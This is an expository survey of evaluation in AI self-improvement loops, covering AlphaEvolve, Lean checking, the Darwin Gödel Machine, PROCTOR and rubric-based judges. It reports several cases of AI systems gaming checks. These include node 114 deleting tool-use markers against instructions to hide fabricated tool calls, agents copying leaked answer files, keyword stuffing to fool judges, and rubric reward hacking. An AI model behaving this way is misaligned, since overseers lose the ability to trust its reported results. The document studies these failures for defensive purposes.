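An exact check only covers what someone wrote down, which may not be what they wanted. In a November 2025 blog post, Terence Tao, a mathematician who suggested problems for AlphaEvolve, described how the system exploited such a gap. The task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The checker accepted distances that agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, where the checker could not distinguish their distances. Tao recommended exact arithmetic, or cautious bounds where measurements are uncertain.

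Users usually have to close these gaps themselves, since they typically supply the evaluator (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions. They often didn't know what they had left out until they saw a result they didn't want.

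Lean has the same problem with theorem statements. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed even though it is false. The mistake does little harm because Lean will never accept a proof of the false statement.

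A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If the assumptions contradict each other, for example by requiring a number to be both positive and negative, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's chat forum that AI systems can make a proof look convincing this way by putting inconsistent variables before the theorem, though he added that such tricks had been rare. He also thinks each added axiom, a claim that the proof assumes without proving, makes the result about twice as hard to trust.

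The most common gap in OpenAI's release was simpler, in that the Lean code didn't state the paper's main result. This was true of about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, and OpenAI never said that the code did state it. One paper proves a conjecture by Christer Lech that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. According to the Xena post, there is no reason to expect problems with the rest, but when the post appeared in November, nobody had systematically checked whether the formal statements matched the papers.

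For some theorems, checking the definitions behind the formal statement is a big job. Axiom's system proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all, and considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is plausible because most mistakes in the definitions would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove, especially if the same system writes both the definitions and the proof.

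Someone also has to run the check, which can require a large machine. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines of Lean, and the Xena post describes running out of memory while trying to compile it. Its writer could confirm that the proof worked only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### What a rejection shows

When Lean rejects a proof, it gives some information about the failure. In an example from Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a short proof that √2 is irrational fails on line 14, and the editor underlines the faulty expression. The line tries to show that the numerator and denominator of a fraction in lowest terms have no common factor, which is true, so only the code needs fixing.

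Failures are much harder to interpret when the problem is open. After a thousand rejected proofs, the theorem may be false, or it may be true but require an idea that none of the attempts contained. The checker rejects the proofs in both cases, without showing which one came closest. Lu's program search needed about a hundredth as many checker calls once it could use counterexamples, but a true theorem has no counterexamples.

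Written diagnoses can help here, but sometimes a finer score is enough. In the matrix multiplication search, Novikov and colleagues ran each evolved program from several random starting points and scored it on the lowest number of multiplications it reached and the share of runs that reached that number. If two programs both get down to 49 multiplications, one in 2 runs out of 10 and the other in 7, the second gets the higher score. The search can then favor the second program even though neither has beaten Strassen's algorithm.

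## Benchmark scores in a self-rewriting coding agent: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite would help. In practice, there is usually no way to prove that an edit to an AI system will improve it. Whether a coding agent benefits from a new tool, for example, depends on how its language model uses the tool.

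In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test on a coding benchmark. Their system, the DGM, starts with a simple coding agent that edits its own code. These edits change the agent's scaffold but not the language model inside it. Earlier self-modifying programs needed more help. Ren and colleagues note that EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own rules of thumb, relied on its user to throw out the bad ones.

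### One round of self-modification

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a project's code and a description of the problem, and its fix has to pass tests that it can't see. One round of the DGM goes like this:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed. It then writes up one general improvement, in the form of a feature request.
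3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child tries 10 benchmark tasks, to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it tries another 50.
5. A child that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks, and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, tries 140 more.
6. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

In step 2, o1 receives the failure logs as feedback, along with the hidden tests for the failed task, so its proposal could in principle put answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues prompted o1 for improvements that would help on any project, and they found no memorized answers when they read the logs and code changes.

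The score matters most in step 1. If α is the share of tasks an agent solved and n is its number of working children, its weight in the draw for parents is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n).

An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves 50% of its tasks and 0.047 if it solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two agents are about equally likely to be the next parent.

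### An archive instead of a strict gate

The DGM has a very permissive gate. In the SWE-bench run, about half of the children could still edit code, and all of those entered the archive. A low score makes an agent less likely to become a parent but never rules it out.

As with AlphaEvolve's database, this helps when a change proves useful only later. Two of the best agent's ancestors, created at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. The DGM kept both, and their descendants later outscored every earlier agent.

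The archive also makes mistakes less harmful. The 40% rule in step 5 is noisy, because an agent that would solve 35% of tasks in the long run still has about a 17% chance of solving at least 25 of 60. But a lucky agent only gets 140 more tests, which will probably correct its score, and an unlucky one stays in the archive and can still become a parent. Errors in AlphaGo Zero's match test did little harm for a similar reason.

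Even with an archive, someone has to choose a single agent to use at the end of the run, and the obvious choice is the one with the highest score.

### Gains and ablations

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Many of the changes were ones a human engineer might have tried. The first agent could only overwrite whole files, while a later one could replace a single passage of text. Other changes made the agent attempt a task several times and had a model pick the best attempt.

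Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system, on SWE-bench and on 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

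The version in the last row lacked a real gate as well as an archive, so its result is weaker evidence for the archive than it looks. It replaced the incumbent with any child that could still edit code, however badly the child scored, so one poor edit could spoil all the later ones. The version that always modifies the best agent is closer to greedy acceptance, and the full DGM beat it by 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. Three repeat runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the gap there. No repeat runs were reported for SWE-bench.

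When the starting agent made all the modifications, early progress tapered off. This suggests the later agents had become better at modifying code as well as at solving benchmark tasks.

The gains partly reflect the choice of tasks. The score rose by 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but by 16.5 points on the full Polyglot benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the gain on unseen tasks alone was probably smaller. The 30-point gain on SWE-bench also comes from tasks that guided the search, so it may be partly overstated too.

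Testing an agent on the benchmark it was not evolved on provides better evidence of real progress. The agent that the DGM evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice as many tasks as the starting agent, although no Polyglot task had influenced it. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, where the score rose from 20.0% to 24.5%. When Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot-evolved agent with two Claude models, it beat the starting agent by only about one point on Polyglot. They take this as a sign that the improvements generalize, but such a small gain is weak evidence.

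### How node 114 got a perfect score

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agent. When its context got very long, Claude sometimes made up tool use. Instead of running a project's tests, it wrote out the command and a plausible result as ordinary text. In one example it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

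To detect made-up tool use, the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever Claude really used a tool. A checking function searched Claude's own text for these markers, since a marker there meant Claude was imitating a tool call. On each of three tasks, an agent earned one point if the log contained no made-up tool use, and a second point if Claude also used tools every time it was called. The final score was the average across the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

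The DGM ran for 150 rounds and produced two agents that stood out. One of them, Node 96, scored 1.67, or five of the six available points. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and then tried various remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from Claude's text when no tool had run. This partly fixed the problem.

Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them. Without them, the check could no longer detect Claude's made-up tool use, which continued as before. A comment in the edited code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", so the change may have started as ordinary tidying.

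The agents couldn't see the checking functions while modifying themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that reward hacking was more frequent when the agents could see them, but give no counts. Node 114 still got around the hidden check without editing it, because the check relied on logs that the agent's own code produced. AlphaEvolve's rule against rewriting the evaluation function would not have been enough to prevent this. A safer design would have the sandbox record the tool calls, outside the agent's reach.

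The scores would not have exposed the problem, since node 114 scored higher than the honest solution. Zhang and colleagues found it by looking at the code change. The archive was useful then because it still contained node 96.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The DGM is built on the assumption that an agent with a high benchmark score is also good at producing better agents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that the connection is weak. On a 60-task version of SWE-bench, they compared the DGM's score for each agent with the best score any of its descendants reached. The correlation was 0.285, where 1 would be a perfect match. A mediocre agent can therefore have better descendants than a high-scoring one.

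Their own system, the HGM, therefore judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It estimates an agent's promise as

(tests passed by the whole clade) / (tests taken by the whole clade).

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its two children pass 24 each. Agent B passes only 24, but its children pass 33 and 36. A's own score is higher than B's, at 50% against 40%. But A's clade, meaning A and its children, has passed 78 of 180 tests, or 43%, while B's has passed 93, or 52%, so the HGM will more often build on B. The choice is partly random, so that agents with few results are still sometimes chosen.

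The HGM also tests agents one task at a time, whereas the DGM tests each new agent on a fixed batch of tasks. So the HGM can stop testing an agent that keeps failing and return to an older, more promising one.

With the clade measure, the correlation with the best descendant rose to 0.778, a figure that gives more weight to agents with more test results. When every agent counts equally, the gap on SWE-bench is much smaller, with 0.512 for the clade measure and 0.406 for the DGM's. On Polyglot, the clade measure correlates clearly better under either weighting. It also has an advantage in timing because it uses later results from an agent's descendants, although Wang and colleagues left out the branch with the best descendant to avoid a circular comparison. For a new agent with no children, the clade score is the agent's own score, so the measure can't help with the first decision.

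The HGM and the DGM both started from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 tasks, and each had a budget of 800 tests. The HGM's final agent solved 56.7% and the DGM's 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The HGM's advantage in computing time was more convincing. It used 517 processor-hours against the DGM's 1,231, partly because it runs more of its work in parallel.

In a larger run on all 500 tasks, the HGM raised its agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. Much of the gain therefore carried over to new tasks, though the two gains are not strictly comparable because the sets differ in difficulty.

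*Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026) presents another self-improving system that uses the clade measure. The system scores its agents with a frozen evaluator, a safeguard that wouldn't have stopped node 114 either.

### What passing SWE-bench tests proves

The DGM and HGM count a fix as correct if it passes the tests. The maintainers of the SWE-bench projects have higher standards. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change, and merging means accepting it.) The maintainers didn't know which changes came from AI.

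The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, therefore measured the agents against this baseline. If maintainers would accept a model's solutions to 34% of the tasks, the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers' scores were about 24 points below the test scores on average, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The baseline is uncertain by about 13 points either way because it comes from only 47 reviews, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

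Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions. Better prompts could probably fix many of those, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human developer would. Other changes broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem, so they were false positives in the ordinary sense. METR studied different agents, so its results don't justify halving the DGM's 50%. But a loop that selects only on tests doesn't reward agents for writing code that a maintainer would want.

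The tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For one mathematics library, the tests covered three bugs when the description covered only one.

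These percentages apply only to the hard tasks. They imply that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%, are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organization, puts the error rate at only 5% to 10%. OpenAI's figure seems more reliable as a lower limit, because several engineers examined each task and another team checked the flaws they reported.

A flawed test does more damage in an improvement loop than in a ranking. In the DGM, o1 could be given a failure on the `get_annotation` task to diagnose, and it would have to propose a general improvement to the agent even if the agent's solution was fine. The loop would then use a round trying to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

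Some of the answers also appeared in models' training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could recall details of fixes or task descriptions, sometimes word for word. Such recall probably distorts the DGM's absolute scores more than its gains, because every agent in the run used the same model. Still, an agent that makes several attempts may draw out more of what the model has memorized.

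OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it has since withdrawn that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, including some with tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass. The best models' pass rate had reached 80.3%. If the estimate is right, those models must pass at least a third of the broken tasks, so part of their score is weak evidence of their ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

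### RSI Bench

RSI Bench, a newer benchmark, tests agents on AI research and has stronger protection against cheating. Yi and Gosai (2026) presented it for Scale Labs in *Introducing RSI Bench* on December 2, 2026. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves the process of building AI. About 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model run faster. In each task, the agent has to improve a working baseline within a fixed budget of at most 12 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

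The agent can run a validation script as often as it likes, but the score comes from a hidden test. The benchmark measures how much of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result the agent closes:

score = 100 · (result − baseline) / (best possible − baseline).

If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the score is 100 · 63/89, or 71. A submission that solves fewer problems than the baseline gets a negative score.

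Only the submission goes into a clean environment for grading, which leaves much less room for a trick like node 114's. Before a task enters the benchmark, other agents try to break its grader, and the task's developers have to fix any exploit that works. A model also checks the records of trial runs for rule-breaking.

Of the 13 models tested, GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. Agents made real progress on infrastructure and on post-training, the later stages of training a model. On pre-training, the first and largest stage, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai found that agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or tried shortcuts.

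They conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. The results support this for single, short research projects, but the benchmark doesn't test an agent that builds on its own improvements for many rounds, as the DGM does. The scale is also harsh in that its best possible result can be an error of zero, which no language model can reach because text is never fully predictable. Even an excellent researcher would get a low score on pre-training tasks that use that scale.

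## Language-model judges in prompt-improvement loops: PROCTOR and a test with planted decoys

A program can't check a contract review by running it, as it can with code, so a team that wants to improve a contract-review agent automatically usually has another language model grade the reviews. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running improvement loops of this kind in production. It describes eleven ways the scores went wrong and concludes that a model-based judge should only advise, while fixed rules make the final decision. Most of the loops rewrote an agent's prompt, and one rewrote a judge's prompt. The loops used ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases each. Nine suites covered contracts and compliance, and one covered code quality.

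### How PROCTOR accepts a change

PROCTOR, the system that came out of this work, divides the loop among four roles:

1. The orchestrator runs the tests, handles the files and applies changes to the prompt. No other role has tools.
2. The critic reads the failed cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not propose new wording.
3. The optimizer turns the diagnosis into a small edit.
4. The teacher reads the edit and judges whether it is general, concise, well structured and possible to follow.

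For a prompt S and a proposed edit p, the acceptance rule has two parts:

- apply p only if M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1
- keep p only if R(S with p) ≥ R(S)

M(p) is 1 if the edit passes every mechanical check, and T(p) is 1 if the teacher approves. R is the pass rate on the training cases, which the orchestrator measures after applying the edit. The mechanical checks normally allow one new example and two changed instructions. They also reject edits that tell the agent to read files or run commands, or that break the prompt's output format. The teacher can't overrule a mechanical rejection. After a rejection, the optimizer gets the reason and can try again, up to three times.

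The order of the checks also saves money, as in AlphaEvolve's cascade. In one run on the 100-case suite, the critic, optimizer and teacher together used about 15,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while the evaluation used about 45 million.

The rule keeps an edit that changes nothing, so useless text can build up in the prompt. R also comes from the same cases that the critic reads, so an edit can pass by suiting those cases. PROCTOR has a held-out set for suites of at least 20 cases, but only uses it to raise a warning. On the 100-case suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out ones, and Wahi considers this unlikely to be a coincidence. But the held-out set had only 19 cases, so the 10.5-point gain is two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one case.

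### Four misleading scores

In an early prototype, a judge rated codebases from 1 to 5, and a loop rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text with no ratings, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 for every quality instead of stopping. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the gate accepted the new prompt, and only a human audit caught the problem.

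For example, suppose experts give three codebases a 2, a 3 and a 4, and a lenient judge gives them a 4, a 4 and a 5. The judge's average error is (2 + 1 + 1)/3, or 1.33. Answering 3 every time gives an average error of only 0.67, although it doesn't distinguish good codebases from bad ones. Checking whether the judge ranks the codebases in the right order would have exposed the problem.

Another loop made an agent worse because of a wrong label. A program converted human reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular phrase, and marked a clause as compliant whenever the phrase was missing. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the program labeled it compliant. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the evaluation counted this as a false alarm. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt to improve the score.

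In the most blatant case, agents learned to copy the expected answers from result files that earlier evaluations had left in their workspace. They scored 100% on the 47-case contract suite, but their true score, with the files and tools removed, was 68.1%. On five other suites, agents also scored 100% with the files, and between 35.3% and 88.9% without them.

In the fourth loop, the judge compared the agent's explanations with reference explanations and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimizer instructed the agent to open every explanation with a standard paragraph full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects. No suite size that Wahi lists could produce both percentages, so the two rates probably cover different numbers of cases and the size of the increase is only approximate.

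Only the keyword stuffing was clearly the judge's fault. Ordinary code filled in the 3s and inverted the label, and copied answers would pass an exact-match check even more easily than they would pass a judge. These failures are good evidence for hiding the answers, auditing labels and stopping on errors, but much weaker evidence that rules are more trustworthy than judges.

### Canary cases

A mistake in one of the contract suite's reference answers exposed the copying. The answer required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. The agents that had read the answer files reported this violation, which no honest review would include.

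Wahi now recommends planting such impossible cases as canary cases. In the support assistant's test set, a canary could be a refund question whose reference answer contains an invented discount code. The assistant has no legitimate way to get the code, so a reply that includes it shows that the answers have leaked. A canary takes little work to write and can detect leaks that nobody has thought of.

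A canary won't detect a wrong label or a judge's bias toward certain words, because neither helps an agent pass an impossible case. An agent could also copy most answers and fail the canary on purpose, although Wahi hasn't seen this happen. Leaving canaries out of the failures that the critic reads would be sensible, because otherwise the loop will waste rounds on a failure that can only be fixed by cheating.

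### The 13 logged rejections

Over roughly 50 rounds, the log recorded 13 rejections and reversals:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to use tools | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the scoring guide | 1 |
| An agent passed a canary case | 1 |

Wahi is too generous in describing each of them as a corrupted or worse version that the checks kept out. The placeholder entry is the gutted prompt, which the gate had accepted. The two edits with too many examples followed the optimizer's instructions, which allowed three examples, while the mechanical check allowed only one.

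The six reversals are the strongest evidence for PROCTOR's design. The teacher had approved all six edits, and one of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. A model that only reads an edit can't reliably predict its effect, so the effect is worth measuring. Some of the smaller drops may have been noise, in which case the gate rejected harmless edits or even improvements.

But the pass rate behind these reversals is often not fully deterministic. In the 147 cases of the two free-form contract suites, an output passes if a language model agrees that it meets a written requirement. The compliance suites use fixed rules to check the agent's classification and quotations, but a language model grades the explanations. The fixed rule R(S with p) ≥ R(S) therefore compares numbers that come partly from a judge.

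The keyword stuffing could get through this gate, because an instruction to begin with a standard paragraph needs only one edit, mentions no tools, keeps the output format and raises the pass rate. Only the teacher could stop it, and Wahi admits that the teacher is a judge with the same weaknesses as the others. There was no comparison with a loop without these checks, so we can't tell from the log how much they improved the final prompts.

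### Judge biases and calibration

The judge of code quality was consistently too lenient. It gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness because the code looked tidy, although the program never released memory and would eventually crash. A human expert gave it a 1. The judge also praised the error handling in another codebase as defensive, although that code silently discarded every error. A contract judge was too strict. It failed an agent for not flagging a stray semicolon, although the agent had flagged an illegal 36-month term.

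*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Averaging over many cases reduces the noise but not the bias, and an improvement loop favours changes that raise either of the first two terms. In the keyword-stuffing case, nearly all of the increase came from bias.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarizes other known biases. Judges can favour an answer because of its position in a comparison, and they tend to favour their own text or text that resembles it. Repeatable scores can also be inaccurate. In one study, two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings. In another, a panel of small judges from different model families tracked human ratings better than a single large judge did.

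Wahi tried to correct the code-quality judge in six rounds, using 54 code directories with reference ratings:

| Round | Prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original scoring guide | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions against leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 0.72 |
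| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Only the last change clearly helped. When the score comes first, the model commits to a number and then justifies it. Wahi argues that a judge can ignore an instruction to be strict, but must write the rationale before the score if the format requires that order.

This explanation is plausible, but the sample is small. Agreement rose from 25 directories in the first round to 28 in the last. Even if the final prompt corrected three ratings and spoiled none, three changes would all go in the right direction by chance one time in eight. The comparison with round 5 is fairer because only the order changed. In that comparison, agreement rose by five directories and the average error also fell substantially.

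Other studies broadly support asking for the rationale first, at least with weaker judges. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning raised the consistency of small Qwen 3 models from 73.9 to 83.5 when the test exploited a bias towards long answers. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), leaving out the explanation generally made judges worse on easier comparisons. On harder ones, it often hurt weaker models badly, while a few of the best models did as well or slightly better without it. Wahi used a single model family from 2026, so a team with a different judge should run its own test.

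Another problem is that, for most of the directories, agreement with the reference ratings means agreement with another language model. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54. A language model rated the other 39, after tuning that brought its ratings within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average.

Wahi also reports that the final prompt agreed with human ratings on 80% of a 15-directory tuning set but only 51.9% of the full set, and attributes the drop to overfitting. If the tuning set was the 15 directories with human ratings, as seems likely, the judge matched 12 of those and 16 of the 39 with model ratings. It's unclear from these figures whether the prompt overfitted to the tuning set or the model's ratings were wrong.

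### The decoy experiment

Wang and Kong (2026), in *Local-First RSI*, compared a rule with a judge for deciding which prompts to keep from the same set of candidates. In their loop, which runs entirely on a laptop, an 8-billion-parameter model rewrites a prompt and a 4-billion-parameter model uses that prompt to condense texts. A fixed program scores the condensed text by adding the share of required markers and the share of required rules that survive, so the maximum score is 2. The original prompt scored 0.65, and seven of nine runs ended between 1.6 and 2.0.

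For the comparison, Wang and Kong took one prompt that was a real improvement and mixed it with decoys, prompts meant to impress a grader without doing the task better. Node 114's trick in the Darwin Gödel Machine gave them the idea. The first gate accepted a candidate if the program's scores rose by enough to pass a paired statistical test. The second relied on Qwen3-32B, a larger local model, which rated the condensed texts from 0 to 10. In the first run, the scores changed as follows:

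| Candidate | Rule score | Rule score, held-out cases | Judge's score | Kept by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | +1.07 | +0.70 | −0.07 | Rule |
| Flattering phrasing | +0.13 | +0.20 | +3.00 | Judge |
| The grader's own vocabulary | −0.20 | −0.20 | +2.27 | Judge |
| Attractive formatting | 0.00 | 0.00 | +2.73 | Judge |

Over three runs, the judge kept 8 of 11 decoys and never chose the real improvement. The rule kept the real improvement every time and none of the decoys. However, the 11 decoys used only five styles. The judge kept eight of the nine decoys in the three styles shown in the table. It didn't keep the other two styles, very long summaries and self-praise addressed to the reader, which appeared only in the third run.

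The rule had a large built-in advantage because it also defined what counted as a real improvement. The "real" prompt came from a change that the same rule had accepted in an earlier run. The judge's criteria also included professionalism, which the rule did not measure. If people were going to read the condensed texts, better formatting with no loss of content might have been worth keeping.

Still, the judge did badly. The real improvement raised the rule score by more than half the scale, so the texts preserved far more of the required content. The judge's score hardly moved, even though its criteria included completeness. For this task, a simple program that looks for the required items is the better gate.

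Wang and Kong conclude more broadly that a judge shouldn't come from the same model family or capacity class as the model proposing the changes. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that a generator and an evaluator with the same weights tend to share errors. But Wang and Kong's experiment had only one judge and one synthetic task, so it can't show whether a different or stronger judge would have done better. They also wrote the decoys themselves, so the result doesn't show how often a loop would produce such prompts on its own.

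### What a rule can't grade

Many qualities have no mechanical test, such as whether an upset customer will find a support reply considerate. Wang and Kong accept that their method can't cover open-ended writing. Wahi considers language-model judges the only option for grading meaning at scale. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which strong judges agreed with human preferences on more than 80% of general chat tasks, which is good enough for many purposes.

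Rules also make mistakes on tasks that look mechanical. To check whether an agent had quoted the right part of a contract, Wahi's team compared its quotation with a reference quotation. They divided the number of different words the two shared by the number that appeared in either, and required a result of at least 0.5. If the reference has 50 different words and the agent quotes only the 20 that matter, the answer scores 20/50 = 0.4 and fails, although human reviewers accepted such answers.

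Other decisions depend on where a rule came from. Suppose the optimizer adds a rule to flag any contract longer than 12 months. The rule will work on new contracts if company policy sets that limit, but it may be useless if the optimizer chose 12 because three failed cases happened to exceed it. The wording is the same either way, so checking it can't distinguish the two cases. PROCTOR leaves this decision to the teacher.

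### Judging with a rubric

A rubric replaces one vague question about quality with a list of specific criteria. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is

rubric score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and third, it scores 7/10.

Rubrics give useful feedback because they show which criteria failed. *Autorubric* (2026) passed the failed criteria to a model, which revised the instructions for a review-writing agent. Another grader scored the agent's new reviews at 0.74, up from 0.58 with the original instructions. Reviews written with experts' instructions scored 0.78.

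These weaknesses become more serious when a model trains on rubric scores for thousands of steps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using scores from either a weak or a strong judge. Three frontier models checked the results. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three checkers rejected.

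With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so the model was increasingly earning credit for things it hadn't done. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. The two judges made similar mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that an answer never stated, or accepted text on roughly the right topic. Splitting compound criteria into single checks would probably prevent some of these errors.

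A stronger judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. After medical training with the strong judge, frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

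This seems to happen because rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. *RubricArmor* (2026) also warns that rubrics written by language models can omit essential criteria or describe them incompletely, so a flawed answer can still score well.

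The judges that worked without the rubric were also models, so their preference doesn't prove what doctors or patients would prefer. But judges usually favor longer answers, and here they preferred the shorter ones, so that bias can't explain the result.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern over time. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on a separate benchmark. A stronger judge's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell, while the training judge's scores kept rising to 72%. To counter this, they ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so the model couldn't rely on the same trick every time. At each step, the judge scored all answers to a question on the same criteria to keep the comparison fair.

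Late in training, ignoring half the criteria raised the average score given by the stronger judge from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Peak scores barely changed on the medical benchmark, so the method mainly slows the decline after the peak. Stopping at the peak would work about as well on that benchmark, but a team has to find the peak first, and the stronger judge costs 20 times as much to run.

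Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods converge as the model learns the rubric. When they stop converging, further training probably no longer helps. This measure closely tracked the frontier models' scores in all four main training runs, whereas the weak judge's scores never indicated a good time to stop.

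### Criteria that change with the system

A fixed rubric also becomes less informative as a model improves and more of its answers meet every criterion. *EvoRubrics* (2026) therefore trains a rubric-writing model alongside the model that answers the questions.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) updates the rubrics while training a model that searches the web and writes research reports. At each step, a language model compares several reports on the same question and proposes new criteria. Some reward useful information that the existing criteria miss. Others penalize tricks that have appeared in the reports, such as copying source text word for word to make the citations look accurate. The system then drops any new criterion on which all the reports score the same and keeps those on which their scores differ most.

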